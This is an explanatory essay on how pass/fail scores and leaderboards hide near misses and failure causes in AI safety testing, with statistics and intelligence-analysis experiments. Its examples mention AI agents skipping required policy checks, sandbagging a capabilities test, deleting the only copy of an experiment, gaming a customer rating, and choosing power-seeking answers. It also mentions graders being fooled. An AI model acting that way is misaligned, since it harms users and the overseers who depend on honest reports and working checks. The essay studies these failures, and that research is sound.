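# How evaluation dashboards and leaderboards shape what AI safety researchers investigate

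## Scores, near misses and the claim to be tested

AI safety tests check whether an AI system does harm, or could do harm if asked. Companies, universities and government institutes run these tests and mostly record the results as scores. A score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers or actions. It may then appear on a leaderboard (a public table that ranks models by score) or an evaluation dashboard (a regularly updated page of scores, with or without a ranking). It may also appear in a model card or system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safety findings.

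Some researchers suspect that these formats for recording findings also affect what the field studies next. They argue that if the results everyone sees are scores, people will work on whatever changes the scores and neglect the runs that almost went wrong and the reasons other runs went wrong.

### One test, from transcript to model card

Suppose an airline is considering letting an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, handle customer requests. Company policy allows a refund only within 24 hours of booking. To find out whether the agent will make changes that the policy forbids, a tester writes 50 customer requests, sets up a copy of the booking system and runs the agent four times on each request, for a total of 200 runs. In one run, a customer writes that he booked this morning, gives his reservation number and asks for his money back. The agent has a tool for looking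 up the booking date but doesn't use it. It cancels the booking on the customer's word, which happens to be true. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in several runs on a simulated airline desk.

The transcript of the run, also called a log, is the full record of what the agent received, wrote and did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs (instructions, rules, tools), execution (the model's reasoning, its actions and the replies it received) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). A reader who gets as far as the cancellation can see that no lookup came before it.

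A grader then gives the run a pass/fail score, which records only whether a run or a model met a set criterion. Here the criterion is that the booking database ends up in the right state. It does, so the run passes, and the score doesn't record the missing lookup. Scores for failed runs also leave out detail. An agent that refunds one ticket a day too late and an agent that deletes a customer's whole account both get a zero.

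Suppose 184 of the 200 runs pass. The dashboard shows only 92%, so a reader can't tell which runs failed. The sixteen failures could come from four requests that the agent gets wrong on all four tries, which would suggest that it misreads a rule. They could also come from sixteen requests that it gets wrong once in four tries, which looks more like carelessness or chance and would need a different fix.

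The model ranks third on the leaderboard. The ranking doesn't show the gaps between scores, so the leader may have passed two more runs or sixteen more. The developer set 90% as the criterion for the model card, where the entry is "policy compliance: criterion met". The entry would be the same for a model that passed 180 of the 200 runs as for one that passed them all.

The detail behind a score still exists. A model card has room for paragraphs, and Kirgis and colleagues note that some prominent agent leaderboards, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs alongside the scores. The detail is missing only from the record that most people read, and how much that matters depends on how many of them also read the transcripts.

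### Near misses and failure causes

The airline run is a near miss, meaning an event that could have led to harm or a failed test but did not. If the customer had lied about the date, the same behaviour would have cost the airline a refund it didn't owe. To find such cases, Rabinovich and colleagues use a language model to convert the written policy into code that checks each rule. They replay every action that changed a record against that code, and search earlier in the run for a lookup that would have supplied the facts the rule depends on. If there is none, the action counts as a near miss, even if the run ended correctly. Among runs that changed data and still ended correctly, 8–17% contained a near miss, depending on the model.

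*Near-Miss* deals with skipped checks, but the category of near misses is wider. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, included the option of underperforming on a capabilities test before the model gave its honest answer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports milder cases, in which agents with perfect scores had skipped a mandatory calculator tool and added up prices in running text, in one example correctly. Whether a correct sum counts as a near miss when the agent skipped the required tool is debatable, and depends on what the rule was meant to prevent.

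Near misses also occur in the opposite direction, in tests where failure is the reassuring result. These tests check whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. An agent that passes four of five milestones and then stops at an expired password counts as a failure, as does one that never got started. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines what a developer may conclude from a "clean sheet" of failed attempts, and finds that much depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run through all the milestones. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, a failure uses up only one attempt, and the risk grows faster with more attempts.

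Ordinary capability tests show that two models with the same low pass rate can differ in how much of the work they complete. *MacAgentBench* (2026) reports that two models each passed 1.4% of 140 tasks that each involve several Mac applications, but their partial scores were 12.9% and 8.9%. Partial scores also need careful interpretation, because some checkpoints only require the agent to leave existing files alone, so a model that finished no task still scored a little above zero. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) proposes tracking the share of verified sub-goals after every step, which also shows when an agent undoes its own correct work.

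Harm that the scoring rule overlooks differs from a near miss because the damage has actually occurred. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader still scored the run as solved.

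People who collect reports of AI accidents define incidents differently. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm events and near misses as incidents, and treat hazards, the conditions that make an incident possible, as a separate category. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts potential danger under "hazard". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions in use and find that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" excludes near misses, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts them. They also find no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses, though mature high-risk industries have such systems. Those industries track near misses because they are plentiful. Wei and Heim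 cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Whether AI incidents follow similar proportions is unknown.

A failure cause is the condition or chain of events that explains why a run went wrong. Counting near misses doesn't reveal their causes. In the airline case, the agent may have skipped the lookup because the customer had already supplied a date or because the instructions were vague, and the count would be the same either way. Rahman and colleagues show how a tally can mislead. They classified 6,967 mistakes across 2,518 agent runs, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. Invalid actions were the most common kind, but most of them resulted from an earlier error in reasoning or planning, so fixing the most frequent error would mostly leave the underlying problems in place. The exact proportions are somewhat uncertain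 because a language model separated the original errors from their consequences, and its labels matched a second model's only moderately well. Identifying the first mistake in a run also doesn't explain why the agent made it.

Tables can hold both kinds of finding. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports near-miss rates in an ordinary table, and they range from 15.6% to 32.5% of the record-changing actions in passing airline runs, depending on the system. Rahman and colleagues turned their annotated first mistakes into a benchmark, and the best of the six models tested located the mistake in fewer than a third of runs. The complaint about formats is therefore much more plausible as a criticism of scores that record only the outcome than as a criticism of tables themselves.

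### Four steps

Someone who argues that leaderboards draw safety researchers away from near misses and failure causes is committed to four things:

1. The format discards information about near misses and causes.
2. Readers attend to what the format shows.
3. Careers, reviewers and companies reward the score.
4. Researchers therefore choose different questions from the ones they would otherwise have chosen.

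Scores lose information partly through arithmetic and partly because bare outcomes are so common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. But the loss would be harmless if researchers routinely read the transcripts.

Whether AI safety researchers attend only to what is in front of them is a question for psychology. Education researchers use the term "representational guidance" for the way a record's format influences what its users notice, discuss and work out. An experimenter can test for it by giving two groups the same material in different formats. One group might get an evidence matrix, a table with evidence on one axis and hypotheses on the other, while the other group gets an argument map, a diagram that links claims to the reasons for and against them.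 Results from students or intelligence analysts apply to AI safety researchers only by analogy, because AI safety researchers can usually rerun a test to check.

The boldest statements about how rewards shape the choice of research questions come from position papers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the researchers Koch and Peterson, who argue that when only record accuracy earns a high-status publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticizes the field for judging work by benchmark numbers and by formal guarantees. This suggests that researchers may be drawn to anything a reviewer can check quickly, including scores.

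Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, go furthest. They argue that benchmarks organise research by shaping who can take part and which questions look fundable, and that this does more harm in safety. Whether a machine can do a task doesn't depend on the evaluator, but people have to work out criteria before they can judge whether it is safe or aligned. A field that scores safety the way it scores capability may never work them out. Their evidence is mostly historical. Around 2000, for example, support vector machines, a rival method, beat neural networks on benchmarks and drew attention away from them. That example concerns machine learning in general, and it is hard to say how much benchmarks delayed neural networks, which also lacked data and computing power at the time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes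 the effect of benchmarks on research communities as a question that has only begun to receive attention.

### The case for tables

Two percentages are much easier to compare than two sets of 200 transcripts. Rankings are stable across datasets in at least one field, even though they seem the crudest record of a result. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reviews the evidence from image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet, on the much smaller CIFAR-10, which uses tiny pictures, and on a dataset built to match ImageNet only in size. Their absolute scores do not carry over. Converting percentages to ranks discarded the distances between scores in the airline example, but it can keep the part of the result most likely to hold on other datasets. The article warns that this stability doesn't extend to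 today's benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models can change the order at the top. The image recognition evidence also doesn't show that safety rankings are equally stable.

Tables also give researchers a shared target. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces modern benchmarks to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, in which research groups compared their methods on one fixed task. Researchers who once got results twice a year could eventually test an idea every hour. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that shared data, shared code and a shared challenge problem together produce a fast cycle of trial and improvement involving many scientists at once. Lotfi and colleagues accept this and call benchmarking an unusually effective choice.

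Scores also make developers easier to hold accountable. A developer that has announced a 90% criterion and scored 85% has less room to explain away the result than one that describes its tests in prose. Model cards began with a similar purpose. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed records of one or two pages, with results broken down by groups such as sex and skin type, so that buyers, regulators and affected people could compare models and see what kinds of error they make. The format spread widely enough for *What's documented in AI?* (2024) to analyse 32,000 cards. The largest AI developers now publish much longer system cards with their safety findings, and *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes generating cards automatically as evidence for auditors.

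However, Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and found that systems rarely serve both accountability and learning, because people who fear a fine stop volunteering what they know. A format that suits a regulator may therefore work poorly for learning about near misses.

### Rival explanations

Even if safety researchers do neglect near misses, incentives rather than the format of the records might be the cause. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. For years engineers had openly documented near misses in which seals in the booster rockets eroded, but these records didn't prevent the disaster. Managers under pressure to launch took each safe return as further proof that the shuttle could fly, and by the night before the launch, the engineers who urged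 delay had to prove that it couldn't. Because Barkett and colleagues chose their cases from famous disasters, they can't show how often a well-documented near miss does lead someone to stop and investigate.

Researchers may also choose their questions first and then pick a format to suit them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes its failed attacks on AI agents in prose, as "what if" cases. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one attempt succeeded, a sequence that a pass rate would not show. But the project was exploratory from the start, so case studies were the natural format. If a survey found more near misses in prose reports than in benchmark papers, the difference would partly reflect how researchers match formats to questions. An experiment that assigns formats at random avoids this problem.

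The last rival is the reverse of the claim, that scores may lead researchers to failures they would otherwise miss. Cohen and Howe hoped for this in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (1988), where they wrote that evaluation should show researchers how and why their methods work, and so how to proceed. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, noticed that commercial systems failed to detect her face. A single failure like that is easy to dismiss, but she and her collaborators then measured error rates for different groups and established that it was part of a pattern, with the systems doing worst on people such as darker-skinned women. If safety scores work like this, research on the causes of failures should be most common around the most heavily used benchmarks, where the four-step argument implies it should be least common.

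## What a pass/fail score discards: the mathematics

Simple arithmetic is enough to check much of the claim that pass/fail scores discard information about near misses and the causes of failure. It also shows where a more detailed score would help, and how much that depends on assumptions about how runs fail.

### Twenty steps, all required

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent passes only if it gets all of them right. Agent A gets any given step right with probability 0.70 and agent B with probability 0.80, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance of passing is the per-step probability p multiplied by itself 20 times:

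P(pass) = p²⁰

That comes to 0.08% for A and 1.2% for B. If a tester runs each agent 20 times, there is a 78% chance that neither passes any run. The dashboard then shows 0% for both, even though B is much better.

The difference reappears if the tester counts the steps that each agent completes before its first error. An agent completes at least k steps with probability pᵏ, and the average of a count is the sum of the probabilities that it reaches 1, 2, 3 and so on:

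average steps = p + p² + … + p²⁰ = p(1 − p²⁰) / (1 − p)

This gives an average of 2.3 steps for A and 4.0 for B. The count is also noisy, so 20 runs per agent would often leave some doubt about which agent is better. The gap between the averages reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) at about 40 runs per agent. The gap between the pass rates needs more than 400 runs per agent to reach that level.

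Step scores can also hide large differences in the length of task an agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to a given level. For a success rate of 50%, pᴴ = 0.5, so H = ln 0.5 / ln p. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and one that gets 99.5% right can do the same for a 138-step task. A chart of step accuracy would show that doubling as a gain of half a percentage point. Someone who only cares about finished work will learn more from the pass rate.

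### Steady progress that looks sudden

The same multiplication is behind a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. By 2022 researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. If a dangerous ability could appear this way, tests on smaller models would give no warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the scoring rule.

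Suppose the answer to an addition problem has five digits and scores 1 if every digit is right and 0 otherwise. As a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its average score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by edit distance, roughly the number of symbols one would have to change to correct an answer. The jumps turned into fairly smooth curves. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure, so some of the apparent zeros had come from testing too little. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

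Later work supports only part of this argument. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on certain tasks starts to rise sharply once a model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls below a threshold, and that this happens with continuous scores too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random choices made at the start of training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could extend what it had learned about addition to longer numbers and one that did so poorly. A researcher who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a jump or a smooth curve, depending on which group each model falls into. The scoring rule probably explains many of the reported jumps, but it can't explain the ones described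 in these two papers.

Continuous scores also differ in what information they keep. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy stage by stage. On one science benchmark, the probability that models gave to the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of the questions. Comparing that probability with those of the wrong options cut the share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong weakened the link further. The Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, didn't restore the link, because much of it had already been lost in the comparison with the wrong options.

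### When failures cluster

Real agents don't fail at each step independently. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on simulated office workflows that chain up to 20 subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. Wan and colleagues work for Postman, which sells tools for this kind of software. The models passed 93% of the subtasks given individually. If failures had been independent, they would have passed about 41% of the 20-subtask chains, but they passed 74%.

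Part of the gap comes from the grading, because the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that something later depends on. The rest is probably because a model that can do the start of a workflow can usually do the remainder. Either way, p²⁰ underestimates the pass rate here, so it isn't a reliable way to infer a per-step error rate from a pass rate.

A pass/fail score doesn't record how a run failed. Of 219 failed runs on these chains, 169 (77%) left every record in the correct state and went wrong only in the final answer, for instance by omitting a field. But 167 of the 169 came from two of the nine simulated environments, so the pattern may reflect those tasks more than agents in general.

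These figures exclude two 20-subtask chains that no model passed in 95 attempts each. A reference solution passes both, so they are possible. However, the grader checks some intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked the ability or the information. Including the two chains lowers the pass rate from 74% to 61%.

### Cutting a measurement in two

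Many safety results, such as how much harmful detail an answer contains, are a matter of degree until someone sets a pass/fail cut-off. In a simple case, statisticians can calculate exactly how much information the cut-off discards. Suppose each run gets a risk score and fails if that score is above the cut-off. The scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a known spread, and the tester wants to estimate their average.

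Measure everything in standard deviations, and let z be the distance from the average to the cut-off. With n full scores, the variance of the estimated average is 1/n. With only pass/fail results, the tester has to infer the average from q, the share of runs that fail. Chance gives that share a variance of q(1 − q)/n. A small shift in the average changes q by φ(z) times the shift, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The variance of the estimated average is therefore q(1 − q) / (nφ(z)²), and dividing 1/n by this gives the share of the information that survives:

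information kept = φ(z)² / (q(1 − q))

When the cut-off is at the average, q is ½ and φ(z)² is 1/(2π), so the share is 2/π, or about 64%. The share falls quickly as the cut-off moves away from the average in either direction.

| Distance of the cut-off from the average (standard deviations) | Runs that fail | Information kept | Pass/fail runs needed to match 100 graded runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
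| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | about 760 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

A pass/fail score loses the most information where safety testers most need it. A developer hopes that serious failures are rare, which puts the cut-off far out in the tail, where almost every run passes and so gets the same score. The exact percentages hold only for a normal curve with a known spread, and only if the grader can measure degrees of risk without error.

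Medical researchers have argued about this for decades. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study by Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials, two thirds of which used a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials were larger on average than the rest, yet their estimates had larger standard errors and reached statistical significance less often. The comparison is imperfect because some outcomes, such as death, are yes-or-no by nature.

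A binary decision can be based on a continuous measurement. People usually defend the cut by saying that doctors must either treat or not treat, much as an AI company must either release a model or hold it back. But a commenter on the post points out that a track coach also has to pick some runners and drop others, and she doesn't replace her stopwatch with one that reads only "fast" or "slow".

### No failures in 300 runs

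If failures are rare enough, the test may not record any. Suppose each run fails independently with probability q. Then n runs all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05. For small q the left side is close to −nq, and the right side is close to −3, so

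q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1%. A service with a million requests a day could then have as many as 10,000 failures a day and still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

The rule of three also holds only if the runs are independent. In the chains that no model passed, 95 independent attempts would put the upper bound on the chance of success at about 3% per attempt. But five attempts by the same model resemble each other, so Wan and colleagues treat each model as one observation and find that a model's chance of passing at least once in five attempts could be as high as 14.6%. Several of the models also come from the same developer, and counting only the roughly seven separate training pipelines raises the bound to 34.8%. For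 the same reason, a safety tester who sends 300 rewordings of ten attacks learns much less than the rule suggests.

The more serious weakness for near misses is that the bound depends only on the number of runs, so it is 1% whether all 300 were uneventful or 40 nearly ended in harm.

### Forecasting failures that the test never saw

Graded scores let researchers use information from close calls. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in several thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less computation, by taking the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. A request at one in a thousand is much closer to failure than a request at one in a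 million, though the model would almost certainly pass a single try at either.

In deployment, much of the danger comes from the few riskiest requests. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions such values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then far enough out in the tail its logarithm follows a straight line:

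log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that one request in 10,000 or one in 100,000 would exceed.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time requests become ten times rarer, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The riskiest request in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%, even though few requests in the test exceeded 0.1%.

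Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models, with machine-written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and underestimates give false reassurance.

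They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that gained it power, in multiple-choice questions under the worst of many system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model). The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

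All of this assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption is doubtful for deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt. A line fitted to ten points is also uncertain, and Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models handle billions of requests a day.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how the forecast can fail. If a kind of request is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other requests. They used the method on real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

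Other researchers have looked for better ways to estimate the tail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues used harm estimates for 30% of 7,725 requests to predict the worst-case risk in the rest, and the predictions were close. The set consisted of 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so the two parts may have been more alike than test and deployment requests usually are. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues use signals from inside the model to identify unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, and allocate more of their sampling budget to those.

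### What counts as close

The usefulness of a graded score depends on how it defines closeness. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to edit distance on these grounds in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. If the right answer to a sum is 9,724 and a model writes 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Edit distance counts this as a near miss, which is reasonable for studying how the model handles digits but absurd if someone is going to use the number.

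Designers of agent benchmarks also disagree about how much credit to give an attempt that partly succeeds. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, describes an attempt that added a required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place. The attempt scores zero under an earlier benchmark's rule, which gives no credit if any critical item fails, but earns partial credit under PPT-Eval's own rule. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) counts a step as failed whenever a step it depends on has failed. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) treats the success rate as too coarse and adds three partial scores, from strict to lenient. An agent that passes four of the five checks at every checkpoint would score 0% if only perfect checkpoints count, and 80% if each checkpoint earns credit for the fraction of checks passed.

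None of these rules would catch the airline agent's skipped lookup unless someone had made the lookup a separate step. A step count would also give the same score to the agent that stopped at the last milestone because of an expired password and to one that reached the same point and refused to go on, though these are very different results for safety purposes.

Grading by degrees also gives the grader more chances to be wrong. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites earlier findings that judgments of single steps vary with how the labels are defined and with the judge's biases. If those errors are large enough, a pass/fail score can be the better record. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* describes such a case in psychiatry. Raters using a scale of how well patients respond to lithium agreed well only at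 one end of it, so a single cutoff near that end outperformed the full score. Pass/fail may likewise be better when a grader can recognise a flawless run but can only guess at the quality of the others.

Developers can train a model to do well on a graded score, just as they can with a pass rate. After Wan and colleagues finished their grader, a reviewer who tried to fool it found six ways, which the team then fixed. That grader gave only a pass or a fail, and one that awards marks for 20 separate steps has more places to attack. Schwarzer and Niekum had to guard against this problem because they correct bad forecasts by training the model until the forecast is right, and a model could make it right by becoming as dangerous as predicted. They therefore let the training change a request's risk score only to lower it.

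## Experiments on evidence tables in intelligence analysis

Psychologists have studied the second step of the argument, that readers attend to what a format shows, using the evidence matrix from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a table that intelligence analysts use to choose between explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. US and UK government handbooks recommend ACH, but Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that few experiments had tested it.

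### The eight steps

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. The trouble is that most of this evidence would fit other answers equally well. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

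1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, ideally in a group of people with different perspectives.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
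4. Reword, merge or add hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't distinguish between them.
5. Go down each column and rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Work out which few items the ranking depends on, and check them again.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
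8. Specify future observations that would change the conclusion.

In step 5, analysts ignore supporting evidence because no amount of it can rule out a rival hypothesis that fits the same facts, whereas one clear contradiction may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Heuer treats the resulting ranking of hypotheses as rough and tells analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst who disagrees with the ranking has probably left something out of the matrix and should add it.

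### A failed safety test in a matrix

Suppose the airline agent fails a test by refunding a ticket 30 hours after booking, when the limit is 24. The simulated customer rates the agent at the end of each conversation. The tester considers three explanations. The agent may have misread the limit as 48 hours. It may have recognized that the refund broke the rules but issued it anyway to get a good rating, which would be reward-seeking. Or the test environment may have been faulty, with the booking system showing the wrong time.

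In the matrix below, C means consistent, I inconsistent (one point) and II highly inconsistent (two points).

| Evidence | Misread instruction | Reward-seeking | Faulty environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent's written reasoning gives the limit as 24 hours | II | C | C |
| 2. The agent refused the same refund in three other runs | I | I | C |
| 3. Its reasoning never mentions the rating | C | I | C |
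| 4. The booking system showed the correct time in ten replays | C | C | II |
| 5. The agent later said that the booking was 20 hours old | I | I | C |
| **Inconsistency score** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| Score with item 4 entered twice | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Score weighted by credibility | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The faulty environment has the lowest score, so it ranks as the most likely cause. Item 2 doesn't count against it because a fault could come and go.

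Suppose the tester also lists an engineer's report that the booking system works. The report is based on the same ten replays, so it adds no new evidence. But it raises the score for a faulty environment to 4, which makes reward-seeking the top-ranked explanation. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which ACH users tended to make this mistake, treating two perfectly correlated items as independent evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

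Weighting the items by credibility also puts reward-seeking first. Dhami, Belton and Mandel studied analysts who had learned a version of ACH that does this. A low-credibility item counts 0.3 points less if it is inconsistent with a hypothesis and 0.6 less if it is highly inconsistent, while a high-credibility item counts 0.4 or 0.8 more. The tester might rate the replays as highly credible, and items 3 and 5 as weak, because an agent can leave its motives out of its reasoning and give a false account later. Reward-seeking then has the lower inconsistency score, at 2.4 against 2.8 for a faulty environment. A tester who trusted the agent's own account more could get the opposite order from the same matrix.

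Supporting evidence affects the result only indirectly. If the tester found a note where the agent had written that a refund should earn five stars, the scores would change only if the tester also marked the note as inconsistent with the other two explanations.

Even with these weaknesses, the matrix contains much more information about the failure than a leaderboard would, because its columns list possible causes and a leaderboard has no column for them. Experiments on ACH can therefore show whether the arrangement of evidence affects a judgement about causes, but not directly what happens to people who see no such evidence.

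### The explosion on the USS *Iowa*

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on the 1989 gun turret explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*, which still has no agreed explanation. They gave 24 employees of a research company three possible causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction produced a spark, or the gun captain planted an incendiary device.

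The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round. The early evidence favoured the ramming and the device, but by the end friction had the least evidence against it. Half the participants learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read, while the other half read without a matrix and rated the evidence only at the end.

Participants generally recognised when an item counted against their current view, but gave it less weight than evidence in favour. ACH reduced this bias only in people who had never worked as analysts. Dhami and colleagues note in their summary that the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with, and that ACH didn't seem to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses. The experiment appeared again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.

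Dividing 24 people by method and experience leaves about six in each group, so these results are fragile. The two halves also rated the evidence at different times, so the experiment partly compared first impressions with hindsight. The only earlier test Cheikes and colleagues knew of was also inconclusive, since ACH helped analysts on one problem but not on another.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

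Dhami, Belton and Mandel used a task with a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to two groups of 25. One group received half a day of ACH training and was told to use the method. The control group could work however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (its base rate) and how common twelve attributes, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They also knew which attributes the man had. If the attributes are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

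| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified all twelve items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on its assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
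| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH training made analysts more thorough in the ways the method prescribes, but no better at finding the right tribe. Neither group did much better than the 25% that guessing would produce.

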